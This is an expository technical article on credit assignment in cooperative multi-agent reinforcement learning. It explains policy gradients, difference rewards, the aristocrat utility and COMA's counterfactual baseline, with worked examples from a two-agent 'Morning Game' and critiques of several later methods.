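# Local critics and counterfactual baselines in multi-agent policy gradients

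## Background: a team of agents that share one reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, which may be programs or robots, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) lists traffic signals, power dispatch and robot control among the field's applications. At every step, each agent picks an action, the actions take effect together, and the team receives a single number as its reward. This makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed, a difficulty called credit assignment. For example, if a team scores 3 on one attempt and 0 on the next, and two of its members acted differently the second time, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which change caused the drop.

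In policy-gradient methods, each agent has a policy that gives the probability of each action it might take. The agent learns by adjusting the policy's numerical parameters in the direction that raises the team's expected reward fastest. This direction has to be estimated from noisy samples of behaviour, so the number used to weight each sample matters a good deal. That number can be the reward itself or the output of a critic, which learns to estimate how good an action is. A joint critic takes in the actions of all the agents, while a local critic takes in one agent's action and averages over what the others might do. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) uses a joint critic and subtracts a counterfactual baseline from the critic's value. The baseline is the same value averaged over one agent's possible actions while its teammates' actions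 stay fixed.

### The task

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP for short. In the version that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, it has the following parts:

- a finite set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states $s$, with a probability distribution over the state in which play begins;
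- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $a_i$ and a set of observations $o_i$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in state $s$;
- an observation function $P(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability of each combination of observations once the new state has arrived;
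- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which yields one number for the team;
- a horizon, the number of steps before play ends, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. (Most tasks need only one of these two.)

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) tests its method on a small soccer game that illustrates these parts. Two learning players face one opponent on a six-by-five grid. The state consists of every player's position and who has the ball. Each player can move in four directions, stay put or pass. It observes only who has the ball and whether each of the four neighbouring cells is open, occupied or off the field, so it does not observe its position relative to the goal. The game ends when the ball enters a goal, and both learning players receive the same reward of +1 or −1.

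Since no agent observes the full state, the latest observation is often too little to act on. An agent does better to keep its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. (In practice a recurrent neural network usually condenses the history into a fixed set of numbers.) The policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ is then the probability of action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. The agents choose at the same moment and without consulting one another, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

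$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the collection of all the agents' histories. From step $t$ onward the team collects the discounted return $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and its aim is to make the expected return from the first step, $J$, as large as possible. Only the learning algorithm uses the reward. A trained agent, as Amato points out, can act without ever receiving one.

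Searching for the best joint policy is feasible only in tiny tasks. With two actions, two observations and three steps, an agent can face seven observation histories, counting the empty one. That makes $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies for each agent and 16,384 combinations for a team of two. At five steps the number of combinations is about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. Better search algorithms help, but the problem is NEXP-complete, which means roughly that the work grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. Gradient methods therefore target a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change of parameters can improve.

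### Values, scores and the policy gradient

The value $V(\mathbf{h})$ is the expected return from joint history $\mathbf{h}$ when all agents follow their current policies. The action value $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected return when they first take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and then follow their policies. The difference $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - V(\mathbf{h})$ is the advantage of the joint action, which measures how much better it is than what the policies would do on average.

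The policy gradient itself comes out of a short calculation. Take for the moment a single controller with parameters $\theta$. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole episode from start to finish, with probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ and return $G(\tau)$. The expected return is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over all episodes, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the thing divided by the thing, so $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, and therefore

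$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, G(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) \,\big].$$

Now, the probability of an episode is a long product. Some of its factors belong to the environment (transitions and observations) and some to the policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish under the derivative because $\theta$ does not enter into them. Only the policy's terms remain, which is why nobody needs a model of the environment to estimate the gradient. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and leaving those rewards out does not change the average. The usual form follows:

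$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, called the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable. The formula therefore shifts probability towards that action in proportion to the return that follows. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, does this after every episode. Its estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many episodes equals the true gradient. Most implementations drop the factor $\gamma^t$, which makes the estimate biased, though Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect the bias to be minor in most problems.

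An unbiased gradient estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose that every episode of a task returns between 99 and 101. REINFORCE then makes a large update towards whatever action it sampled, good or bad, and the small differences between actions emerge only when many updates are averaged. Subtracting a baseline from the return before it multiplies the score reduces this noise. With a baseline of 100, the multiplier lies between −1 and +1, and an action that does worse than usual loses probability. The expected gradient does not change as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

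A critic is the natural source of a baseline, and it can also stand in for the return. In an actor-critic method the policy is the actor, and the critic is a second learned function, for instance an estimate $\hat V(h)$ of the value. Waiting for the end of an episode to correct the critic would be slow. Temporal-difference learning corrects it after every step instead, by comparing its estimate with the reward that has just arrived plus its own estimate one step later. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

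$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t).$$

If the critic values the current history at 2 and the next one at 3, the reward is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $\delta_t = 0.7$, and the estimate of 2 moves up by some fraction of 0.7. The actor can also multiply its score by $\delta_t$ instead of $G_t$, because when $\hat V$ is accurate, the average of $\delta_t$ for a given history and action equals the advantage. The actor then doesn't have to wait for the episode to finish, but errors in the critic now carry over into its gradient.

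### How the joint gradient splits

With a team in place of the single controller, the parameters fall into blocks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, one for each agent. The probability of a joint action is a product, and so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i;\, \theta_i).$$

Differentiate this with respect to the parameters of one agent, $k$. Those parameters appear in a single term, the other $n-1$ terms vanish, and what is left is

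$$\nabla_{\theta_k} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k(a_{k,t} \mid h_{k,t}) \Big].$$

The joint gradient concatenates these $n$ pieces, each of which is an agent's own score times the team's shared return. An agent can therefore estimate its piece from its own history, its own actions and the common reward, without a record of what its teammates did. If all the agents update this way at once, the team takes the same step that a central computer with the full record would take.

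Peshkin and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2000 and remarked that the effectiveness of the distributed method was perhaps surprising. Their proof relies on the sum of logarithms and on the fact, easier to overlook, that joint histories come from the same distribution whether one machine runs all the policies or separate agents run one each. This is why they required the agents to learn simultaneously. Amato states the condition as the same algorithm, on the same data, with updates at the same time, and adds that methods which break it lose their guarantee of convergence, though they may still work in some domains. The derivation also assumes that each agent has its own parameters. When the agents share one network, as they commonly do, the shared parameters appear in all $n$ terms, and their gradient is the sum of all the agents' contributions.

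In the theorem, the separate learners are equivalent to a central learner that must still choose independently for each agent. A controller that can correlate the choices can do more, as Peshkin and colleagues illustrated with a meal. Suppose the ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If one agent controls the drink and another the food, and each independently follows its own 10-to-90 split, 18% of meals are mismatched. When the aim is simply to maximize expected reward in a Dec-POMDP, however, at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, and agents following deterministic policies need no shared randomness to coordinate. Peshkin and colleagues therefore had to stipulate, for the sake of argument, that a varied diet is better than a constant one.

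A more serious limitation is that gradient ascent stops at local optima. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium when no agent can raise its payoff by changing its own policy alone. Peshkin and colleagues proved in 2000 that some local optima are not Nash equilibria, although Lyu and colleagues cite that work for a guarantee that the local optimum is one. A large change in one agent's parameters may help even where a small change would do harm, and the gradient reflects only the effect of small changes.

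The method still did well in the soccer game. Two memoryless learners considerably outperformed a central Q-learner, a program that learns action values and picks the highest, when it had only the two players' partial views. The Q-learner found a good policy on some runs and a bad one on others. The two learners also learned to cooperate to some extent, since their results fell significantly against both a greedy and a defensive opponent when they could not pass. These results, averaged over ten runs on a field of thirty cells, show that a shared return can be enough for a team of two. They do not show how well the method works in larger teams, where each agent's return depends on more choices made by other agents.

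### What "decentralised" can mean

Authors use the word "decentralised" for three different properties, and a method may have one without the others.

"Decentralised" most often describes how the agents act. Execution is decentralised when each agent chooses its actions from its own history alone, as the Dec-POMDP requires. Training can still be centralised. A team may learn in a simulator where a central program has every agent's observations and actions, and perhaps the true state, and its designers may discard that program once training ends. This arrangement is usually called centralised training for decentralised execution, and the method of Foerster and colleagues is an example.

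"Local" can also describe the update. Because the joint gradient splits by agent, each agent can update its own parameters and no others, and the only derivative it needs is that of its own policy. But the number that multiplies its score may come from anywhere, including a critic that takes the whole team's actions as input, so a local update can still depend on information that only a central program holds.

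Finally, agents can train without any central computer. Jiang and colleagues call training "fully decentralised" only when the agents share no actions, experiences or network parameters, either during training or afterwards. Each agent then has to treat the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too. Some researchers have used the same phrase for agents that exchange messages with their neighbours, but Jiang and colleagues count that as a separate setting, and Amato would call it distributed or networked learning.

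In the "independent actor-critic" of Foerster and colleagues, the critic evaluates only an agent's own action, but all the agents share one actor network and one critic network. Amato counts such sharing as a form of centralised training, which would rule it out for agents that train without a central computer. Even agents that share only the reward must synchronise their updates for the equivalence with the joint gradient to hold.

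### The Morning Game

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) turns the earlier vodka and pickles example into the Morning Game, which is small enough to illustrate these ideas with numbers. Agent 1 picks pickles or cereal, and agent 2 picks vodka or milk. The team gets a reward of 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for anything else. The agents observe nothing and act only once, so their histories are empty and the return equals the reward.

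Let both agents begin with uniform policies, choosing each option half the time. Agent 1 has one parameter $\theta$, the logit of cereal, while the logit of pickles stays at 0. The probability of cereal is then $p = e^\theta / (e^\theta + 1)$, which equals 0.5 when $\theta = 0$. The score for cereal is the derivative of $\log p$, which is $1 - p = +0.5$. The score for pickles is the derivative of $\log(1-p)$, which is $-p = -0.5$. The four possible breakfasts are equally likely:

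| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Probability | Payoff | Agent 1's score | Payoff × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | milk | 0.25 | 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| cereal | vodka | 0.25 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| pickles | milk | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| pickles | vodka | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average of the last column is $(1.5 + 0 + 0 - 0.5)/4 = 0.25$. Direct differentiation gives the same answer. If $q$ is the probability of milk, the expected payoff is

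$$J = 3pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Its slope in $p$ is $4q - 1$, which is 1 when $q = 0.5$, and $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p) = 0.25$, so the true gradient for agent 1 is 0.25. The positive sign agrees with the average payoffs in Lyu et al. (2024), where cereal earns 1.5 and pickles earn 0.5 with a partner whose policy is uniform.

By symmetry, agent 2 has the same gradient with respect to the logit of milk. If both agents add 0.25 to their logits at the same time, the probabilities of cereal and milk each rise from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.14.

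The slope $4q - 1$ also shows how a correct gradient can lead to a poor result. When agent 2 picks milk less than a quarter of the time, agent 1's gradient points towards pickles, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. A team that starts with both probabilities below a quarter will therefore drift to pickles and vodka and keep collecting 1 instead of the available 3. From the uniform start, the true gradient of 0.25 leads to cereal and milk, but a single breakfast gives agent 1 an estimate of 1.5, 0 or −0.5, depending partly on what agent 2 poured.

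## How the counterfactual baseline is computed

The counterfactual baseline builds on an idea that predates deep reinforcement learning, which is to compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had acted differently. Earlier versions relied on either a hand-picked alternative action or a reward that changed whenever the agent learned, and the present form is easiest to understand as a way to avoid both.

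### Difference rewards

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) studied large groups of learning programs, each maximising its own payoff. They looked for payoffs that make the whole group do well, and wanted them to have two properties. An agent's payoff should be aligned with the team's reward, so that any change of action that raises one also raises the other. It should also depend mainly on the agent's own action. Giving each agent the full team reward fully satisfies the first property but does badly on the second. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

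Alignment survives if the designer subtracts from the team's reward any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action, since that quantity is the same for all the actions the agent might compare. The difference reward makes use of this freedom. It subtracts the reward that the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big),$$

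where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. If the default amounts to doing nothing, $D_i$ measures what the team gains from having the agent at all. Wolpert and Tumer call this payoff the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film.

The second term is the reward the agents would have received if one of them had taken a default action instead. A simulator that can return to the same state can compute it, but this takes a separate simulation for each agent at every step. Foerster and colleagues note that this is impossible in StarCraft, the video game on which they tested their method, and in the real world. Other researchers replaced the simulator with a learned approximation of the reward, but the designer still had to choose the default action.

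The Morning Game shows how the choice of default matters. Agent 1 must eat either pickles or cereal, so one of them has to be the default. If the default is pickles, cereal earns a difference reward of +3 when agent 2 pours milk and −1 when agent 2 pours vodka, while pickles always earn 0. If the default is cereal, pickles earn −3 with milk and +1 with vodka, while cereal always earns 0. The gap between the two foods is the same either way, so both defaults rank them correctly. But a policy-gradient learner multiplies its score function by these rewards, so it learns nothing from any breakfast at which it ate the default food.

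### The aristocrat utility

Wolpert and Tumer's other payoff does without a default. It subtracts the average reward over the agent's own possible actions, each weighted by the probability that the agent would take it:

$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_i}\big[ R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, b)) \big].$$

They named it the aristocrat utility, roughly because it measures how much better an agent's action is than its average action. Under approximations that they describe as usually benign, no other payoff of this subtractive form gives the agent a clearer signal.

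*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) tested the aristocrat utility on 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device has a fixed distortion, and its agent decides whether to include it in a subset. The goal is to bring the subset's average distortion as close to zero as possible. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, agents that received only the shared reward had trouble learning at all, and a simple greedy search fell in between. With 1,000 devices, the gap between greedy search and the aristocrat utility grew to as much as a factor of twenty. The team's reward here is an explicit formula, however, so computing a counterfactual takes only a little arithmetic.

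Aristocrat utility also has a problem in principle, which Wolpert and Tumer call the self-consistency problem. The average depends on the agent's current action probabilities. Once the agent starts to maximise the new payoff, those probabilities change, and the payoff is no longer the aristocrat utility of the policy it now follows.

Suppose that agent 2 always pours milk, and that agent 1 stores a utility for each food and favours the food with the higher one. While agent 1 chooses each food equally often, the average reward is 1.5, so cereal (reward 3) has a utility of +1.5 and pickles (reward 0) have −1.5. When the probability of cereal rises to 0.9, the average becomes 2.7, and the utilities become +0.3 and −2.7. If the stored utility of pickles is still −1.5, the gap appears to be 1.8 instead of 3. Cereal still ranks first here, but a third food with a reward of 2.9 could overtake it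 if that food's stored utility dated from when the average was low.

Wolpert and Tumer mention ways around the problem that don't rely on a fixed default action, but they found it easier in practice to return to one. They recommend a default close to the agent's average action, even if it is "illegal" because it takes every action fractionally. According to Foerster and colleagues, later work mostly kept to default actions for the same reason.

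### The counterfactual advantage

The method of Foerster and colleagues, known as COMA, puts the aristocrat utility into a policy gradient. It replaces the reward with the joint critic's value of the joint action, which includes the rewards still to come:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(\mathbf{h}, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

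The sum is the counterfactual baseline, and $A_i$ is the counterfactual advantage. If the simulator provides the true state, the critic takes it as input instead of the joint history $\mathbf{h}$.

A learned critic removes the need for a simulator because it can estimate the value of a joint action that the team did not take. Amato describes COMA as computing the difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. Averaging over the agent's policy removes the need for a default action. As for self-consistency, the baseline still changes whenever the policy does, but a policy-gradient learner does not store the advantage and use it to choose actions. It computes a new advantage from the current policy, multiplies the score by it and discards it. The baseline contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so its dependence on the policy does not bias the gradient.

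In the Morning Game, with both policies uniform and a critic that has learned the payoffs exactly, agent 1's baseline is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.5$ when agent 2 pours milk. When agent 2 pours vodka it is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The four breakfasts then give:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Value | Baseline | Advantage | Advantage × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | milk | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
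| pickles | milk | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +0.75 |
| cereal | vodka | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| pickles | vodka | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

The last column averages 0.25, which is the true gradient. Its entries depend only on agent 2's drink, whereas the estimates from the plain reward also varied with the food.

When agent 1 chooses cereal and agent 2 chooses vodka, the team earns 0. An ordinary baseline, the average payoff of 1, would give both agents an advantage of −1. The counterfactual baseline gives agent 1 an advantage of −0.5, because pickles with vodka would have earned only 1. It gives agent 2 an advantage of −1.5, because cereal with milk would have earned 3. Each advantage measures the effect of one agent's choice, so the two need not add up to the team's loss.

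### One round of training

COMA repeats a cycle of four steps. The settings below are the ones that Foerster and colleagues used for StarCraft.

1. The agents play a few episodes with their current policies, and the program records everything. All agents share one actor network, so each agent in each episode counts as one entry in a batch of 30. A team of three therefore plays ten episodes per round.
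2. The program trains the joint critic on these episodes.
3. For every agent at every time step, it computes the counterfactual advantage from the updated critic and the agent's action probabilities.
4. It multiplies each advantage by the corresponding score, adds up the results over the episodes and updates the actor. Then it empties the record and starts again.

During play, each agent mixes the actor network's output with a uniform distribution. It picks action $a_i$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\,p(a_i) + \varepsilon/|U|$, where $p$ is the network's output and $|U|$ is the number of actions. Over 750 training episodes, $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.5 to 0.02. With ten actions, each action therefore has a probability of at least 5% at the start and 0.2% later on. This helps the agents explore and gives the critic some data on actions to which the network gives low probability, whose values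 the baseline also needs.

The critic learns by a refinement of temporal-difference learning. The one-step version relies heavily on the critic's own next estimate, which may still be poor. Waiting for the full return avoids this but brings in the noise of the whole episode. Between the two lie targets that use $m$ actual rewards before falling back on the critic:

$$G_t^{(m)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_{t+m-1} + \gamma^m \hat Q(\mathbf{h}_{t+m}, \mathbf{a}_{t+m}).$$

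The method known as TD($\lambda$) mixes all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step:

$$y_t = (1-\lambda) \sum_{m \ge 1} \lambda^{m-1} G_t^{(m)}.$$

The critic then takes a gradient step that reduces the squared error $\big(y_t - \hat Q(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\big)^2$, starting at the end of the episode and working backwards. Foerster and colleagues found that $\lambda$ affected results more than any other setting, and they chose 0.8, which gives the one-step target a weight of 0.2, the two-step target 0.16 and the three-step target 0.128. The targets use estimates of $\hat Q$ from the target network, an older copy of the critic that the program refreshes every 150 training steps. Without this copy, each update to the critic would also change its targets.

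The Morning Game has no next step, so every target is the payoff, but the order of events still matters. If the critic starts with a value of 0 everywhere, cereal with vodka has an advantage of 0 until the team has tried pickles with vodka and the critic has begun to learn that this combination has a payoff of 1. The advantage then moves towards −0.5.

### A critic with one output per action

The obvious network for a joint critic would take the state as input and have one output per joint action, or $|U|^n$ outputs for $n$ agents with $|U|$ actions each. Five agents with ten actions each would require 100,000 outputs.

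COMA moves the teammates' actions from the network's output to its input. To evaluate agent $i$, the network takes in the global state, agent $i$'s observation and the other agents' actions. It outputs $|U|$ numbers, one for each action agent $i$ could have taken. For agent 1 in the Morning Game, the input would be "milk" and the outputs would be 3 for cereal and 0 for pickles. The baseline is the average of the outputs weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 1.5 here. The advantage is the output for the action taken minus the baseline. One pass through the network therefore provides every value in the formula. All the agents use the same critic, so a single batch covers the whole team. In the example with five agents, the output layer shrinks from 100,000 numbers to ten, and the four teammates' actions add only 40 binary inputs.

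Even with a smaller output layer, the critic must still represent values across a joint action space that grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *COSAC*. Each recorded step also provides a target for only one of the $|U|$ outputs, the one for the action the agent took. The baseline relies just as much on the other outputs, which the critic must learn from similar situations elsewhere in the data. Foerster and colleagues were optimistic about this because neural networks can generalise well over large input spaces. They reported that exploration limited the size of their teams more than the critic did, though their largest team had five members.

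Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, are less confident in the critic. Its targets contain its own estimates, those estimates shift throughout training, and the values depend on everyone's actions. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, therefore applies the aristocrat utility to the reward function itself where the designer knows it, and otherwise to a network that learns to predict the immediate reward. Predicting rewards is ordinary regression with a fixed target, though the reward also depends on the joint action. At each step, agent $i$ multiplies its score by the discounted sum of its difference rewards from then on:

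$$\Delta G_{i,t} = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \Big( r_{t+l} - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s_{t+l})\, R\big(s_{t+l}, (\mathbf{a}_{-i,t+l}, b)\big) \Big).$$

In a one-step game this is the same as COMA with a perfect critic, but in longer tasks the two differ seriously. Each later bracket averages to zero over the agent's choice at that step, whatever state its present action led to. In expectation, only the immediate bracket affects the update, so the agent gets no credit for moving the team towards a state with better rewards. Castellini and colleagues present the subtracted sum as a baseline that leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but their proof treats the sum as independent of the agent's present action, which helps determine the later states. COMA's baseline involves only the current step, and its critic's values already include the later rewards.

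Amato calls COMA very influential but not widely used, since newer methods tend to outperform it.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a power setting has infinitely many possible values, so the network cannot have an output for each. The sum in the baseline becomes an integral over the agent's policy:

$$b_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \int \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(\mathbf{h}, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)\, da_i'.$$

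Foerster and colleagues tested only discrete actions, but they suggested two ways to compute the baseline's integral over continuous actions. One is to choose forms for the policy and the critic that let the integral be solved analytically. For example, if the policy is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the critic's value is a quadratic $c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 a^2$ in the agent's own action $a$, the baseline is exactly $c_0 + c_1 \mu + c_2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$. However, a quadratic critic can represent only one peak or trough for each combination of the other inputs.

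The other way is to sample. The program draws $M$ actions from the agent's policy, evaluates each of them with the teammates' actions unchanged, and averages:

$$b_i \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} Q\big(\mathbf{h}, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i^{(k)})\big), \qquad a_i^{(k)} \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i).$$

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2021) adapts COMA to Gaussian policies in this way. The critic takes the agent's own action as an input and has a single output, so computing the baseline takes $M$ evaluations instead of the one needed in the discrete version.

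That can take a lot of computation. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of baseline for the separate joints of a single robot as well as for teams. It notes that running a deep network can take longer than a step of a fast simulator, and proposes using the critic's value at the agent's average action as the baseline, which needs only one evaluation. Wolpert and Tumer used their fractional default for the same reason. In the quadratic example, the critic's value at the average action leaves out the term $c_2\sigma^2$, so it is close to the true average when the policy is narrow or the critic is nearly linear. Even a poor approximation does not bias the gradient, as long as it does not use the action the agent took.

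Some tasks do not need a critic. *Teal* (2022) applies a variant of COMA to traffic in wide-area networks, where each agent divides one demand for data among the available routes. An allocation does not affect future demands, so the task ends after one step and the reward can replace the critic. The program samples random reallocations for one demand, holds the others fixed, and computes how the total flow would change. This is the older difference reward computed with a simulator, which takes little compute to run in this setting.

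The baseline can also be learned directly. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) train a separate network that takes the teammates' observations and actions and the agent's own observation, but not its action. The training target is the TD($\lambda$) return. A network that minimises squared error learns the average target for each input, and because the agent's action is not an input, the average is over the agent's policy. For example, if agent 2 pours milk, agent 1's network is trained on returns of 3 and 0 in equal numbers and learns a baseline of 1.5. The method, MA-POCA, requires neither a list of actions nor samples from the policy.

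MA-POCA also uses attention, a mechanism that accepts any number of inputs, so agents can join or leave during an episode. In one of the test games, an agent must sacrifice itself to kill a dragon so that its teammates can take the key. Over ten runs per task, MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA with fixed teams and much faster when agents could appear or die. These results are weak evidence about the effect of the learned baseline, however, because Cohen and colleagues also gave their version of COMA a separate baseline network, so the two methods differed mainly in their use of attention.

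### A default action that changes with training

Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, brings back the default action without requiring the designer to choose it. The method draws the default at random from the agent's replay buffer, which stores actions the agent took earlier in training. The baseline is the critic's value when this single action replaces the agent's own. As the agent's behavior changes, so do the actions in the buffer and the defaults drawn from it. In a driving simulation with three controlled cars, the defaults for two of them were at first close to straight ahead. After 100,000 episodes, these two had learned to avoid oncoming cars by turning left, and their defaults were mostly slight left turns.

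An inaccurate baseline does not bias the policy gradient as long as it does not depend on the agent's current action. Huang argues for the SAFE method on the grounds that sampling the baseline from the policy does bias the gradient, because the critic has had little training on some of the sampled actions. But Huang's own proof that SAFE is unbiased relies only on this condition, which fresh samples from the policy also meet. Poor estimates for rare actions can make a baseline less effective at reducing noise, which is a sensible reason to prefer familiar actions.

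The experiments are hard to interpret for a similar reason. SAFE's collision rate was 2.9% with two controlled cars and 8.2% with five, compared with 85.9% and 100% for COMA. But COMA had to choose among five coarse manoeuvres, such as "left lane" or "slower", while SAFE could set the steering angle freely, in a task where a small change of heading can cause a crash. SAFE also did better in the fairer comparison, against a continuous COMA that samples its baseline, but Huang ran this test in only one scenario, with three runs.

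Two further points make it doubtful that the default action explains the improvement. First, a single action from the buffer gave better results than an average over 30 to 100 of them. Huang attributes the average's worse results to additional bias, but the proof also covers the average. Second, SAFE is meant for deterministic policies, whose gradient uses the derivative of the critic's value with respect to the agent's own action. A baseline that does not depend on that action has a derivative of zero, so subtracting it should not change the gradient.

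## When subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

A few lines of algebra show that the counterfactual baseline does not change the average update. If it did, the agents would be optimizing something other than the team's expected return. But the algebra relies on an assumption about how the agents choose their actions, and some common arrangements violate that assumption.

### The proof

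Take one agent $i$ at one time step. Fix the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ (and the state, if the critic uses it), and fix the teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$. The baseline $b(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$ is then a single number, and only the agent's own action is still random. The average of the baseline times the score is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \,\big]
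&= \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; b(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\; \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \\
&= b(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \\
&= b(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \\
&= b(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\; \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \;=\; b(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\; \nabla 1 \;=\; 0.
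\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the average written out, assuming that the agent's action still follows $\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i)$ when we know what the teammates did. The second line takes the baseline out of the sum, because it is the same for every action the agent might take. The third holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. Finally, the probabilities add up to one for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

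The result is zero for every history and every combination of teammates' actions, so it is also zero on average over them. Foerster and colleagues give this proof for actors that share one network, but the sharing makes no difference because each agent's term is zero separately. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, state that the expected gradient is unchanged for any baseline that is a function of the state and the other agents' actions, provided that the agents choose independently.

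In the Morning Game with uniform policies, the two scores of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. When agent 1 picks cereal 90% of the time, the score for cereal is 0.1 and the score for pickles is −0.9. These also cancel when weighted by their probabilities, since $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$.

Even a badly wrong baseline can leave the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose a program uses a baseline of 100 when agent 2 pours milk and −7 when agent 2 pours vodka. From the uniform start, the four breakfasts give agent 1 updates of −48.5, +50, +3.5 and −4, which still average 0.25, the true gradient. But the −48.5 update has the wrong sign and is nearly 200 times too large, so a bad baseline makes learning much noisier.

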